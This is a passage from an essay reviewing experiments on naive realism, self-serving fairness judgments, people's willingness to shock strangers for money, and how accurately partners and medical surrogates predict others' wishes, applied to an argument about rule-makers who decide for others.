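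Each side thought the programmes favoured the other. Each also believed that the editors personally leaned towards the other side, and that the programmes would give neutral viewers a worse opinion of its own side.

The two groups disagreed about fairness partly because they judged the same content by different standards. A viewer who is sure that Israel bore most of the blame will think that a balanced report lets Israel off lightly. When the researchers adjusted statistically for what the students said they had seen, the two sides still gave very different judgments of fairness.

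But the students also disagreed about what they had seen. The groups' average estimates of favourable references in the same tape differed by 26 percentage points, so at least one group was wrong by 13 points or more. Some of that gap could come from different ideas of what counts as favourable. The forecasts about neutral viewers are harder to explain this way, because partisans would presumably like to believe that neutral people will side with them. Vallone and colleagues could not tell whether the partisans noticed different things, or noticed the same things but better remembered the attacks on their own side.

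The experiment doesn't show which side was nearer the truth, because nobody analysed the broadcasts independently. The neutral students' ratings were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students on every question, but the researchers warned against concluding that the pro-Israeli side was right. American opinion had generally favoured Israel, so students who called themselves neutral may have leaned towards it without realising. The neutral students who knew more about the conflict also gave ratings about midway between the two sides.

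Among both pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students, those who rated themselves as better informed saw more bias against their side (correlations of 0.31 and 0.41, respectively). They may have known more that the programmes left out. They were also more emotionally involved, though involvement predicted perceived bias less well than knowledge did. The researchers had tried to measure knowledge with a 16-question quiz, but disputes about the facts made it hard to score, so they relied on students' self-ratings.

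The pro-Arab group was small, the issue was unusually bitter and everyone attended the same university. But other researchers have since found the same effect in scores of surveys and experiments on many topics, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on these 95 partisans.

The experiment bears on Christiano's claim that nobody can confirm equal treatment just by inspecting laws and policies. Two groups inspected the same 36 minutes of news for fairness and disagreed about which side it favoured, although no money or policy depended on their answers. Vallone and colleagues expect even the most impartial referees, marriage counsellors and labour arbitrators to face similar accusations of bias. An official who treats two groups equally may therefore convince neither. The experiment can't show that an equal vote would convince them, because the students judged broadcasts, not procedures.

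### How perceived bias grows with disagreement

The hostile media experiment compared opposite camps. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* describes two later studies by Ross and his colleagues that tested whether people think worse of others' reasoning the more they disagree with them.

The first study, shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, gave participants five positions on American policy towards Afghanistan, from all-out war on terrorism to complete reliance on diplomacy. They chose the position closest to their own, the next most acceptable and the least acceptable. Half then rated how far eight factors had influenced their own view, and the other half rated the same factors for other people who shared that view. Four were respectable, such as logic and knowledge of the region, and four were not, such as wishful thinking and ideological rigidity.

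Participants described people who agreed with them much as others described themselves, as strongly influenced by the respectable factors and little influenced by the rest. They thought supporters of the next most acceptable position were more biased, and supporters of the least acceptable position much more so. This complicates the bias blind spot, because it suggests that people who presume they are objective also presume that anyone who agrees with them is.

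In the other study, Stanford undergraduates gave their opinions on ten subjects, including abortion, capital punishment and Hillary Clinton. Each then received another student's anonymous answers, rated how similar the two sets of opinions were, and judged how much good reasons and biases lay behind each set. The more disagreement students perceived, the less they attributed the other student's opinions to good reasons relative to biases (correlation of −0.47).

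Disagreement mostly affected how much credit students gave the other student for good reasons. The more disagreement they perceived, the fewer good reasons they saw behind the other student's views, with a correlation of −0.58. The correlation between perceived disagreement and perceived bias was only 0.18. Perceived disagreement therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in credit for good reasons and about 3 per cent of the variation in perceived bias. So it is slightly misleading to say that people see those who disagree with them as more biased. The students mainly thought that the other person had a weaker case, and they decided this from a list of answers, without hearing any of the other person's reasons.

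The students also saw a little more bias, relative to good reasons, in their own views when the disagreement was larger (a correlation of 0.26). This is modest evidence that disagreement leads people to question themselves, though they questioned the other person more. We can't tell which judgment came first, because the students rated the amount of disagreement themselves, and those who thought the other student's answers foolish might have exaggerated the difference. Partisans also exaggerate their differences. Robinson, Keltner, Ward and Ross found in 1995 that people overestimate how polarised their peers are on subjects like abortion and affirmative action, and Sherman, Nelson and Ross (2003) suggested that opponents in many political debates have more in common than they recognise. If so, people discount each other's reasons partly because they overestimate how much they disagree.

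### What happens to an objection

Everyone who sets rules for other people gets some of them wrong, and complaints from the people affected are one of the easiest ways to find out which. Because of naive realism, a value-setter could hear every complaint and still learn very little, since they may dismiss the people who disagree as biased.

Suppose a housing official sets rules for tenants, and some tenants object. If she thinks the rules simply reflect the facts, she may first assume the tenants have misunderstood and send them a clearer explanation. Some still object. She has now told them the facts, so she needs another reason for their objections, and an obvious one is that the rules are expensive or inconvenient for them. She concludes that they object because they are tenants. She may be polite and even sympathetic, but she now treats the objections as evidence about the tenants and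 no longer as evidence about the rules.

The tenants' experience of the rules may not help them, although it is the main thing they know that the official doesn't. In the study of Cornell athletes, each group thought that its own position was enlightening and the other group's was biasing. Two companion studies found the same pattern between white and minority students on affirmative action, and between Arab and Jewish students on the Middle East. The official could likewise treat the tenants' experience as the source of their bias.

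Her colleagues may not help either. If they agree with her, she will probably think they have been as objective as she has, as participants in the Afghanistan study thought of people who shared their position. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* also suggests that people begin to doubt themselves when they disagree with a whole group, especially a well-informed one with varied views that doesn't look like a bloc. This is a conjecture, but a plausible one. If it is right, people who object to a rule because it affects all of them in the same way will have trouble raising such doubts, because they look like a bloc.

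In these studies, the researchers measured what people thought of those who disagreed with them. They did not put anyone in charge of a rule or test whether people went on to ignore good advice, so the claim that a value-setter would learn less from objections is an inference. The capital punishment study gives it some support, since its participants looked harder for flaws in evidence they disliked. Still, an official has duties and a reputation to protect, and the tenants can complain to her superiors, so she might listen more carefully than a student filling in a questionnaire.

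### Kelly's defence of the charge of bias

Part of the psychologists' theory is that people think their current opinions are the reasonable ones. In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* they admit that this part is "dangerously close to being tautological", because a person who knew that something was distorting one of her judgments, and knew what the undistorted judgment would be, would presumably change it.

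Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, challenges the idea that this pattern is a mistake. In his book *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), he argues that bias typically involves a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. A biased coin departs from the standard set by a fair one, and a biased referee from the norm of impartiality. In *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot*, Kelly (2023) applies this to disagreement, arguing that in some circumstances people who hold a view are committed to thinking that those who reject it are biased as well as mistaken, simply because of the way they disagree.

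For example, a hospital manager might score ten treatments from 0 to 10 by how much they deserve funding, then ask a group of patients with chronic pain to do the same. On six of the treatments, the patients' scores differ slightly from hers, in no particular direction. On the other four, which are all treatments for pain, their scores are always three points higher. If her scores are correct, the patients systematically overrate pain treatments, so she can't consistently stand by her scores and deny that theirs lean in one direction. If their scores had differed from hers by three points in random directions, she would only have to think the patients mistaken, not biased.

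The patients can reason in the same way and conclude that the manager underrates pain. Kelly thinks this explains why people so often answer an accusation of bias with one of their own. Each side is being consistent, and neither needs to be vain or dishonest.

The argument is sound, and it shows that some of what psychologists call naive realism is just part of believing something. But the manager's conclusion depends entirely on her scores, which she hasn't checked, and gives her no new reason to trust them. She would think the patients biased whether she had weighed the treatments perfectly or had no idea what years of pain do to a person, so thinking it can't help her find out which is the case.

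To check it, she needs a test that could turn out either way. She could ask people who have had both chronic pain and one of the other conditions, or look at how patients' lives changed after each treatment. Kelly argues that introspection is necessarily an unreliable way to detect one's own biases, so that even God could not have made creatures who detect them reliably this way. If he is right, the manager needs evidence from outside her own mind, and the patients she was about to discount are an obvious source.

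*Bias*, a critical review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, raises the same difficulty. The reviewer suggests that if your opponent has as much reason to accuse you of bias as you have to accuse him, perhaps you should both become less confident. Kelly replies that someone who is in fact unbiased will generally be in a stronger position to resist such doubts. The reviewer answers with the example of a man who has a reliable inner sense of direction but no evidence of it. Blindfolded and spun round, he points north every time, but the reviewer holds that he is no more rational in believing he is pointing north than someone who guesses correctly. Whether Kelly or the reviewer is right about rationality, Kelly's reply is little use to the manager, because she doesn't know whether she is unbiased.

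Kelly suspects that "the rich get richer" and the poor get poorer, in that people who start with accurate views will judge other people and sources well and so become more accurate, while people who start with biased views will trust the wrong sources and become less accurate. A value-setter who has misjudged the people affected will tend to discount the objections that would have corrected her.

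Even the first step, inferring bias from systematic disagreement, is questionable. The reviewer describes a basketball referee who always calls one kind of foul wrongly, equally often against both teams. His errors are systematic, but most people would call him incompetent, not biased. The reviewer also argues that people who follow misleading evidence, such as those who once believed that the sun went round the earth, aren't biased. The patients might score pain treatments highly because they count lost sleep and lost work, while the manager counts only years of life. They would then disagree systematically with her about what should count. She could discover this by asking them, but calling them biased would give her a reason not to ask.

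An answer that suits the person giving it is better grounds for suspecting bias than disagreement alone. In an excerpt from his book in Princeton Alumni Weekly, Kelly recalls that Plato thought true courage was most likely to be found among philosophers. That is suspicious, and not just implausible, because Plato was a philosopher. The manager can fairly apply the same test to the patients, who stand to gain from more money for pain treatment. She should also apply it to herself if low scores for expensive treatments make her budget easier to balance. In either case, the test only gives her a reason to look more closely.

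Kelly's argument also covers only part of what the psychologists found. It justifies a pro-Arab student who is sure of Israel's guilt in calling a balanced broadcast too kind to Israel. It doesn't justify the pro-Arab students in reporting more than two and a half times as many favourable references to Israel as the pro-Israeli students did. It also doesn't fully excuse the undergraduates who decided that a stranger had poor reasons without hearing those reasons.

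The argument does, however, support the sincerity premise. If simply holding a view often leads people to call those who disagree biased, then an honest and careful value-setter will do so too, and telling her to be more conscientious won't stop her. The argument doesn't support the projection and discounting premises, since the manager could have scored the pain treatments correctly and still treated the patients as biased. But both the experiments and Kelly's argument make Christiano's assumption of lasting disagreement easier to believe, because each side has a sincere reason to discount what the other tells it.

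## Judgments of fairness and harm when one's own interests are involved

Few of the people in the naive realism experiments stood to gain or lose money by their answers. The discounting premise, that people give harms to others less weight than harms to themselves, needs a test on people who have something to lose. Two well-known experiments come close to such a test, and their results seem to conflict. People arguing over compensation in a mock lawsuit expected a neutral judge to lean towards their side. But people who could earn money by giving electric shocks wanted more money to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves.

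### A mock lawsuit

People can favour themselves in a division without caring less about the other person, because there is often more than one reasonable rule for dividing things. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a 1979 experiment in which David Messick and Keith Sentis asked what someone should earn for 10 hours' work if someone else had earned $25 for 7 hours. Participants said $35.24 on average when they had worked the 10 hours themselves, and $30.29 when the other person had. Equal hourly pay would have been $35.71. So participants gave themselves almost exactly the same hourly rate, while their average for the other person was about halfway between $35.71 and an equal $25 each.

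Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer studied the same tendency in a dispute, in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Pairs of participants acted out a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. Both read the same file, with testimony from each side and reports from witnesses, and each knew that the other had read it. They had 30 minutes to agree on a payment, and every delay cost both sides legal fees. If they failed to agree, the defendant had to pay what a judge had awarded after reading the same file. The participants didn't know that the award was $30,560.

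Before the bargaining began, each participant guessed the judge's award, with a reward for coming close, and named a settlement they thought fair. Across the experiments with this case, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice the defendants'. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were much more likely to end up before the judge. In the 1995 experiment, 28 per cent of the pairs who knew their roles from the start failed to settle.

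A plaintiff might name a high figure because she believes it or because she is bargaining, and paying for accurate guesses helps separate the two. The guess concerned something a third party had already decided, so a plaintiff who was only bargaining and privately expected $30,000 would have done best to guess $30,000 and then demand $60,000 from the defendant. The plaintiffs and defendants still made different guesses, which is good evidence that they saw the case differently and weren't just pretending.

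The reward result is weaker evidence about fairness itself, since nobody could reward participants for naming the correct fair settlement. The reward also gave people only a reason to be accurate, which the pleasure of expecting to win may have outweighed. But the researchers also warned participants about the bias, and this changed neither its size nor the number of settlements. Participants expected their opponents to be biased and thought themselves immune, as people did in the bias blind spot experiments. The bias persisted despite both the reward and the warning, which strongly supports the sincerity premise.

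### When the bias enters

The researchers told other participants their role only just before the bargaining. These participants showed no self-serving bias in their guesses, and only 6 per cent of the pairs failed to settle. The settlement rate is the more telling result, because these participants had as much money at stake as everybody else and paid the same fees for delay. If people simply gave the other side's losses less weight, they should have bargained just as hard regardless of when they learned their role. The bias seems to enter while people are reading, when a plaintiff can dwell on the driver's mistakes and pass over the motorcyclist's. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review these experiments in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* and conclude that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information.

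The experiment is therefore not clear evidence for the discounting premise, because the defendants may not have thought that the motorcyclist's injuries mattered less than their own money. They could have given the injuries full weight and concluded that he had brought them on himself. Christiano's argument can survive this, since a person loses just as much when a ruler misreads the facts as when the ruler undervalues their suffering. But the bias would then be one of interpretation, as in the projection premise, except that people would be interpreting the evidence to suit themselves instead of assuming that others are like them.

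The basic result has held up fairly well. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got results "largely in line" with the original. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, had already found that negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome favoured their own side in a different bargaining task, where failure to agree led to a costly strike.

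Babcock and Loewenstein also found signs of this bias among experienced negotiators, in a study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Lecture slides from MIT raise two sensible doubts about that study: negotiators may make strategic statements, and they weren't assigned to their sides at random, so the two sides could differ in other ways. The laboratory work avoids the second problem through random assignment, but its participants were students playing a game rather than real negotiators.

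The stake need not be personal. Stark and Milyavsky report in *The Role of Need for Cognitive Closure* that earlier research shows lawyers and law students are, on average, prone to self-serving judgments of fairness when they represent a client. In an exercise with an imaginary client, a lawyer loses nothing if the client loses, except perhaps some pride. Taking a side may therefore be enough to bias a person's judgment, including that of value-setters who act for an organisation, such as an AI company with products to sell. A value-setter could truthfully say that she had nothing to gain and still read the evidence as her organisation's advocate.

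### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

If selective reading causes the bias, making people look for weaknesses in their own case should reduce it. Babcock and colleagues tested this on 98 business students at Chicago and Pennsylvania, using the same lawsuit. The students' bargaining results counted towards their grades in a negotiation class. Half of the students made their guesses right after reading the file. Before guessing, the others read a short note saying that people in disputes don't always think carefully about the weaknesses in their own case, and then listed the weaknesses in theirs.

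| Average result | Control (26 pairs) | Listed weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's guess | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Five-minute rounds needed (failure counts as 7) | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

In the control group, nearly every plaintiff expected a higher award than the defendant did. Among the students who had listed weaknesses, the defendant was about as likely as the plaintiff to expect the higher award. Only one of these 23 pairs failed to settle, compared with 9 of the 26 control pairs.

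The list itself probably accounts for most of the effect, because warnings without a list had done nothing in the earlier experiment, and other researchers have reduced other biases by asking people to think of arguments against their own view. But the note may also have helped in a simpler way. Plaintiffs read that awards are often lower than plaintiffs expect, and defendants read that awards are often higher than defendants expect, so students could close the gap just by moving their guesses in the suggested direction. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that either side had come closer to $30,560, since both sides could agree on a wrong figure.

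This result is awkward for the correction premise, because a few minutes of writing removed most of the bias without giving anybody an equal say or any other power. The students didn't show their lists to their opponents or to the judge, so the effect didn't depend on argument between the two sides.

But the students could list the weaknesses only because they had just read a 27-page file that included the other side's testimony. A councillor redesigning a street has no such file unless somebody has asked the residents, and she can't list an objection she has never heard. The exercise works well for someone who is neglecting relevant information they already have, but it would do much less for someone who never received it, like the men in Christiano's example of office talk.

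An official would also have to know that she had a case before she could look for weaknesses in it. A plaintiff knows there is a defendant, but an official who thinks she is simply applying the facts may not see herself as taking a side, and so would have no reason to list the weaknesses in her position.

### Shocks for money

In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014) tested much more directly how much weight people give to another person's suffering. They recruited 80 pairs of strangers and made one member of each pair the decider and the other the receiver, without telling either who the other was. Everyone first received shocks, which the researchers adjusted until they were mildly painful for that person. The deciders therefore knew what the shocks felt like, and the researchers told them that the receiver's shocks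 would match the receiver's own pain threshold.

Each decider then sat alone at a computer and made about 150 choices between a smaller sum with fewer shocks and a larger sum with more, such as 7 shocks and £10 or 10 shocks and £15. The decider always got the money, but the shocks went to the decider in half of the choices and to the receiver in the other half. At the end, the researchers carried out one of the choices. The deciders knew their choices would remain secret.

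The University of Oxford's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others* reports that, on average, deciders gave up 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p to spare the stranger. They wanted an average of 30p for each extra shock they received themselves and 50p for each one the stranger received. The researchers call this pattern "hyperaltruistic", whereas people who discounted others' pain would be expected to set lower prices for the stranger than for themselves. Deciders also took longer over choices that affected the stranger.

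The deciders were less generous with money. When they could give some of their winnings to charity, they gave 20 per cent on average. Crockett thinks exchanging money brings out a selfishness that people don't show when they can spare somebody pain.

Other studies have replicated the effect, though it was sometimes smaller. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015), the 89 volunteers who took a placebo rather than a drug paid about 10p more per shock to spare a stranger than to spare themselves, half the original difference. The pattern also appears when the shocks are imaginary. In *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, online participants chose the less painful option 46 per cent of the time when the shocks were for a stranger and 37 per cent of the time when the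 shocks were for themselves.

### Where the generosity stops

In the original experiment, deciders could sacrifice only money for the stranger. Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, also tested whether deciders would accept pain for the stranger's benefit. Their 63 participants accepted or refused packages of money and shocks, and the money and the shocks could each go to either the participant or a stranger. Participants again refused more packages when the stranger would get the shocks and they would get the money than when they would get both. But they refused most often when they would get the shocks and the stranger would get the money. Overall, they gave themselves more money and less pain than they gave the stranger.

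This last arrangement may be the most realistic one for a value-setter. A councillor who won't accept a slower drive to work so that the residents can sleep is refusing to give something up for someone else's benefit, and she doesn't have to inflict anything that feels like an injury. The people most reluctant to shock the stranger were no more willing than others to take shocks on the stranger's behalf, so a councillor who would never knowingly hurt anyone might still refuse the slower drive.

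The generosity also depends on whether people are gaining money or avoiding a loss. Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, had 80 people make 240 choices each. In half of the choices, accepting more shocks brought the decider more money, and in the other half it meant losing less. The preference for sparing the stranger appeared when there was money to gain and disappeared when there was a loss to avoid. Officials can describe many harmful decisions as avoiding a loss, for example when they cut a service to stay within a budget. Still, when avoiding a loss, participants treated the stranger's pain and their own about equally, so even this result doesn't support the discounting premise.

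Both groups of researchers use a simple formula to describe such choices. In the version that Zhang and colleagues give, the value of taking the more painful option is

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for people who care more about the shocks. A person is indifferent when ΔV is zero, which happens when each extra shock brings in κ/(1 − κ) of extra money. If the money is in pounds, a κ of 0.2 means a price of 25p per shock and a κ of 0.3 a price of about 43p. The researchers estimate one κ for shocks to oneself and another for shocks to the stranger.

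κ sets the weight of the shocks relative to the money, so it could be higher for the stranger because people think a stranger's pain matters more, or because they value money less when they earn it from somebody else's pain. The prices alone can't distinguish these explanations. *Modeling Morality in 3-D*, a review, favours the second. In a brain-scanning study it describes, people who demanded more to shock a stranger showed a weaker response to the money they earned from those shocks in a region that responds to rewards. Their brain responses to the prospect of the stranger's pain did not predict how much more they demanded.

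People also put strangers first less often when they can't profit. In *Social redistribution of pain and money*, 15 of 47 participants (32 per cent) kept more than half of the shocks when they only had to share them out, whereas more than half of the deciders put the stranger first when they traded pain for money. This fits the idea that people dislike profiting from someone else's suffering. But Volz and colleagues found that when the stranger received both the money and the shocks, participants weighed the two about as they did when they took the money themselves. They were still more cautious about the stranger's shocks than about their own, although they made no profit.

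Crockett and colleagues suggested in 2015 that deciders may also be cautious because they can't be sure how badly a shock hurts someone else, and it might be intolerable. If so, this uncertainty can lead people to protect others too much. The receivers in the experiment by Volz and colleagues were later participants in the same study, and participants choosing for themselves gave more weight to the money than the pain. So the deciders probably misjudged the strangers' interests, though not in their own favour, by turning down some packages that the strangers would have been glad to take.

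### How both findings can hold

People seem selfish about money and kind about pain partly because the researchers measured different things. In the lawsuit they asked for judgments, while in the shock experiments they observed choices. A choice, whether selfish or generous, is weak evidence about whether the person's judgment was biased. The deciders could have thought the stranger's pain as bad as their own and still have refused to cause it, because most people think that hurting somebody for money is wrong.

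The situations also leave different amounts of room for interpretation. A decider choosing between 7 shocks and 10 knows who will suffer, how much, and that she will be responsible, and the stranger hasn't done anything to deserve a shock. A defendant reading 27 pages of conflicting testimony has much more to argue about. Participants in the 1979 pay experiment had no conflicting testimony, and everybody knows what ten hours of work are like, but there were still two reasonable rules for turning hours into dollars. So a bias can appear even when the harm or effort is clear, as long as it isn't clear what anybody is owed for it.

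In *Social redistribution of pain and money*, participants corrected an unequal split of money more often when they had the smaller share than when they had the larger one. They had the same opportunity to favour themselves when splitting pain, but the researchers found no significant difference of this kind.

Deciders who are cautious because they don't know how much a shock will hurt still know that it will hurt. The men in Christiano's example of office talk didn't recognise the harm at all, so this kind of uncertainty couldn't make them cautious. Even when people know about a possible harm, uncertainty about whether it will happen may make them less careful with strangers. In *The effect of uncertainty on pain decisions for self and others*, participants gave a stranger's pain less weight when it was only a risk than when it was certain, while they gave their own pain, if anything, slightly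 more. They were still more careful with strangers than with themselves overall, so the finding gives Christiano's argument only modest support.

The discounting premise is therefore false as a general claim. People don't readily trade a stranger's obvious suffering for a small profit, at least when the stranger has done nothing to deserve it. A more defensible claim is that people favour themselves when the harm is hard to see or when it is open to dispute who should bear it. Most rules produce harms of this kind. A parking charge or a hospital's opening hours affect thousands of people slightly, some of them only possibly, and the person who writes the rule seldom meets them. The lawsuit resembles rule-making more closely than the shocks do, but it is still a poor model because a defendant has an opponent who pushes back and an official may not.

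### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers could find out more by keeping the shock experiment and changing one thing at a time.

If people are careful because they understand the harm, they should be less careful when they know it only from a written description, such as one of an unfamiliar noise, and more careful again once they have heard the noise. Imaginary shocks are not a good test of this because most people can picture an electric shock well enough.

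If people are careful because they hate to profit from pain, it should matter little whether they have felt the harm. Their extra caution should also disappear when the money goes to somebody else. Volz and colleagues ran a similar test and the caution remained, so this explanation is probably incomplete.

If people become biased when there is something to interpret, they should be biased even about a shock that both people have just felt, as long as it's unclear who should receive it. Researchers could test this by giving each pair conflicting evidence about which of them had caused an accident and letting one of them divide the shocks accordingly. The bias should shrink if that person reads the evidence before learning which of the two people she is, or if she lists the weaknesses in her own case.

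In each version, the researchers would need to collect judgments as well as choices. They could pay deciders to predict how the receiver would rate the harm, and ask people with no stake to judge the same division. Deciders who predicted the rating correctly and still called a lopsided division fair would be discounting the receiver's harm in Christiano's sense, while those who predicted too low a rating would have misunderstood it.

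## How accurately partners, relatives and politicians predict what others want

The deciders in the shock experiments knew what a shock felt like, but people who decide for others usually have to guess what someone else wants. Researchers have compared the guesses of partners, relatives who make medical decisions and politicians with what the other people said they wanted, and the guesses are often poor. Poor guesses alone don't establish the projection premise, that people interpret others' interests on the model of their own, because someone can badly misjudge another person without doing that.

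### Two ways to score a guess

Researchers can score a guess for accuracy, meaning how close it comes to what the other person wants, or for egocentrism, meaning how close it comes to what the guesser wants. Suppose again that Anna rates a quiet street at 8 out of 10. She guesses correctly that Carla would also say 8, so her guess is both completely egocentric and completely accurate. Ben, who is 19, would say 4, but Anna thinks all young people love noise and guesses 2. Her guess is two points too low, which puts it further from her own rating than Ben's actual rating is.

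Making people less egocentric needn't make them better at predicting what others want. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, cite a 1987 study in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately by giving their own. They argue that psychologists often mistake lower egocentrism for greater accuracy because they study people they already know disagree, such as buyers and sellers or Republicans and Democrats. With such pairs, anything that moves a guess away from the guesser's own view tends to bring it closer to the truth, even if the guesser has learned nothing about the other person.

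### Imagining and asking

Across 25 experiments by Eyal and colleagues, people told to imagine themselves in another person's place predicted slightly less accurately than people who got no special advice. When the researchers described the experiments to 336 online workers, 68 per cent expected the first group to predict better.

In one task, participants looked at photographs of 24 faces and decided whether each person was happy, sad, angry or afraid. The researchers asked some of them to imagine being the person in the picture. These participants reported trying harder to adopt that person's perspective and took longer, but in the first experiment they averaged 17.9 correct answers, against 19.1 for the others. Across the first 15 experiments, which used this task and similar ones such as spotting fake smiles, the instruction lowered accuracy by about a quarter of the typical spread between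 people. However, one of the three experiments on smiles found a gain.

The instruction did make people less egocentric. In four of the experiments, participants also read about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and goes out to play. Her sister then moves it to a red one. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in the red container, which she has no reason to do. In one experiment they put the chance at 39 per cent without the instruction and 28 per cent with it. Being less egocentric necessarily makes people more accurate on this task, because their own knowledge of where the violin is misleads them, but it didn't make them more accurate with the faces.

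Because people know little about a stranger in a photograph, the researchers also tested people who knew each other. In one task, run twice, participants predicted how much their romantic partner liked 37 activities, including tennis, bowling and doing the dishes, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who imagined being their partner were slightly more accurate than the others in the first run (an average error of 1.15 points against 1.21) but less accurate in the second (1.33 against 1.13). In both runs, participants got about a third of the answers exactly right but thought they had got between 58 and 67 per cent right.

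The last experiment also tested asking the other person directly. The researchers recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average, and one member of each couple predicted the other's answers to 20 statements on a seven-point scale. Epley's examples in *Be Mindwise* include "I like to pay cash whenever possible" and "Our family is too heavily in debt today". Some predictors could use any method they liked. Others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. The rest spent five minutes asking their partner about all 20 statements or about half of them. The partners answered in words, so the predictors still had to turn these answers into numbers.

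| What the predictor did first | Average error (points) | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 1.15 | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 1.21 | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

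A person who picked numbers at random would get about 3 of the 20 exactly right, and partners who had been together for ten years got about two more. Counting only exact matches is harsh, since an average error of 1.46 points isn't terrible on a seven-point scale. But asking questions for five minutes helped far more than knowing someone for ten years and trying hard to imagine their answers. Predictors who asked about half of the statements improved only on that half. Researchers had designed the statements to be unrelated to one another, so in ordinary life the answer to one question may give a better clue to the next.

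Asking unsurprisingly helped, but the predictors barely noticed. Those who had asked about everything got more than twice as many answers right as those who had imagined their partner's day, yet on average they thought they had got only about one more right. When they rated their confidence directly, the groups didn't differ reliably. The number of answers a person thought she had got right was also almost unrelated to the number she had.

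Perspective taking slightly lowered people's confidence when they judged strangers from pictures or videos, but made no reliable difference when they predicted the answers of people they knew or had just talked to. Participants who judged strangers, if anything, slightly underestimated their accuracy. Those who predicted the answers of people they knew or had met were far too confident, whatever instructions they were given. An official who has spent years among the people she makes rules for may therefore be the least likely to think of asking them.

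### How much of the error was egocentric

Projection probably explains little of the couples' average error of 1.46 points. Among predictors given no special instructions, the correlation between their own opinions and their partner's real opinions was 0.31, and the correlation between their own opinions and their guesses was 0.35, so they assumed only slightly more similarity than there was. On average, the partner's real answers were 1.77 points from the predictor's own, and the guesses were 1.62 points away. Averages can hide a few people who projected heavily and others who did the opposite, but most of the error seems to come from not knowing the partner's opinions.

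In seven of the experiments, the researchers also asked some participants to assume that the other person saw things just as they did. These participants' guesses became much more egocentric but not reliably less accurate, presumably because the people in the experiments had a good deal in common. A value-setter who differs more from the people affected would lose more accuracy by projecting her own views onto them. The experiments provide no evidence that she could correct this by trying harder to imagine their perspective.

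Imagining other people's interests can even make things worse. Epley describes an experiment in which sets of four people represented groups that fished the same stock of cod. They talked for 25 minutes, and then each person decided how much to catch. Before deciding, some foursomes had to consider what each of the others would think was fair. They imagined the others as greedier than they really were, grew more distrustful and behaved more selfishly, and their stock collapsed fastest.

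### Relatives deciding for patients

When a patient can't speak for himself and has left no instructions, relatives have to guess what he would want. Most American states direct doctors to a surrogate, who is either someone the patient named or the next of kin. The surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment. Surrogates are a useful test of the projection premise because they are required to set their own wishes aside.

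Unconscious patients can't confirm whether a surrogate has judged their wishes correctly, so researchers study people who can still make their own decisions. They ask these people what they would want in imaginary cases, such as months in a coma after a stroke with little hope of waking, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios, mostly about treatment to keep the patient alive. The surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time.

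Surrogates whom patients had picked were no more accurate than those the law would have assigned. Pairs who had discussed the patient's wishes did no better than pairs who hadn't. Several studies found that doctors were less accurate than relatives. Accuracy could be lower at the bedside than in these studies, since real surrogates are frightened and tired and may not understand the medical facts.

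Talking didn't help here, though five minutes of questions helped the couples a lot, perhaps because the couples discussed the very statements they were about to predict. A father who tells his daughter that he doesn't want to be a burden hasn't told her whether he would accept a ventilator for two weeks. She may be in the same position as the predictors who asked about ten statements and were no better at predicting the other ten.

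Newer research gives a similar picture, with some exceptions. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review, reports a median agreement of 71 per cent and includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with clearly better predictions. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that discussion mainly makes surrogates less likely to admit that they don't know what the patient would want. A study cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* found that only 35 per cent of African American dialysis patients and their surrogates agreed about the goals of care, and that the surrogates' confidence had little to do with whether they agreed.

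None of these figures shows in which direction people err. A daughter who wrongly predicts that her father would refuse a ventilator may be thinking of what she would want, what she has heard about old men, or something he once said about a neighbour. To test whether she is projecting her own wishes onto him, researchers would need to know her wishes as well as his.

### Guessing from what most people want

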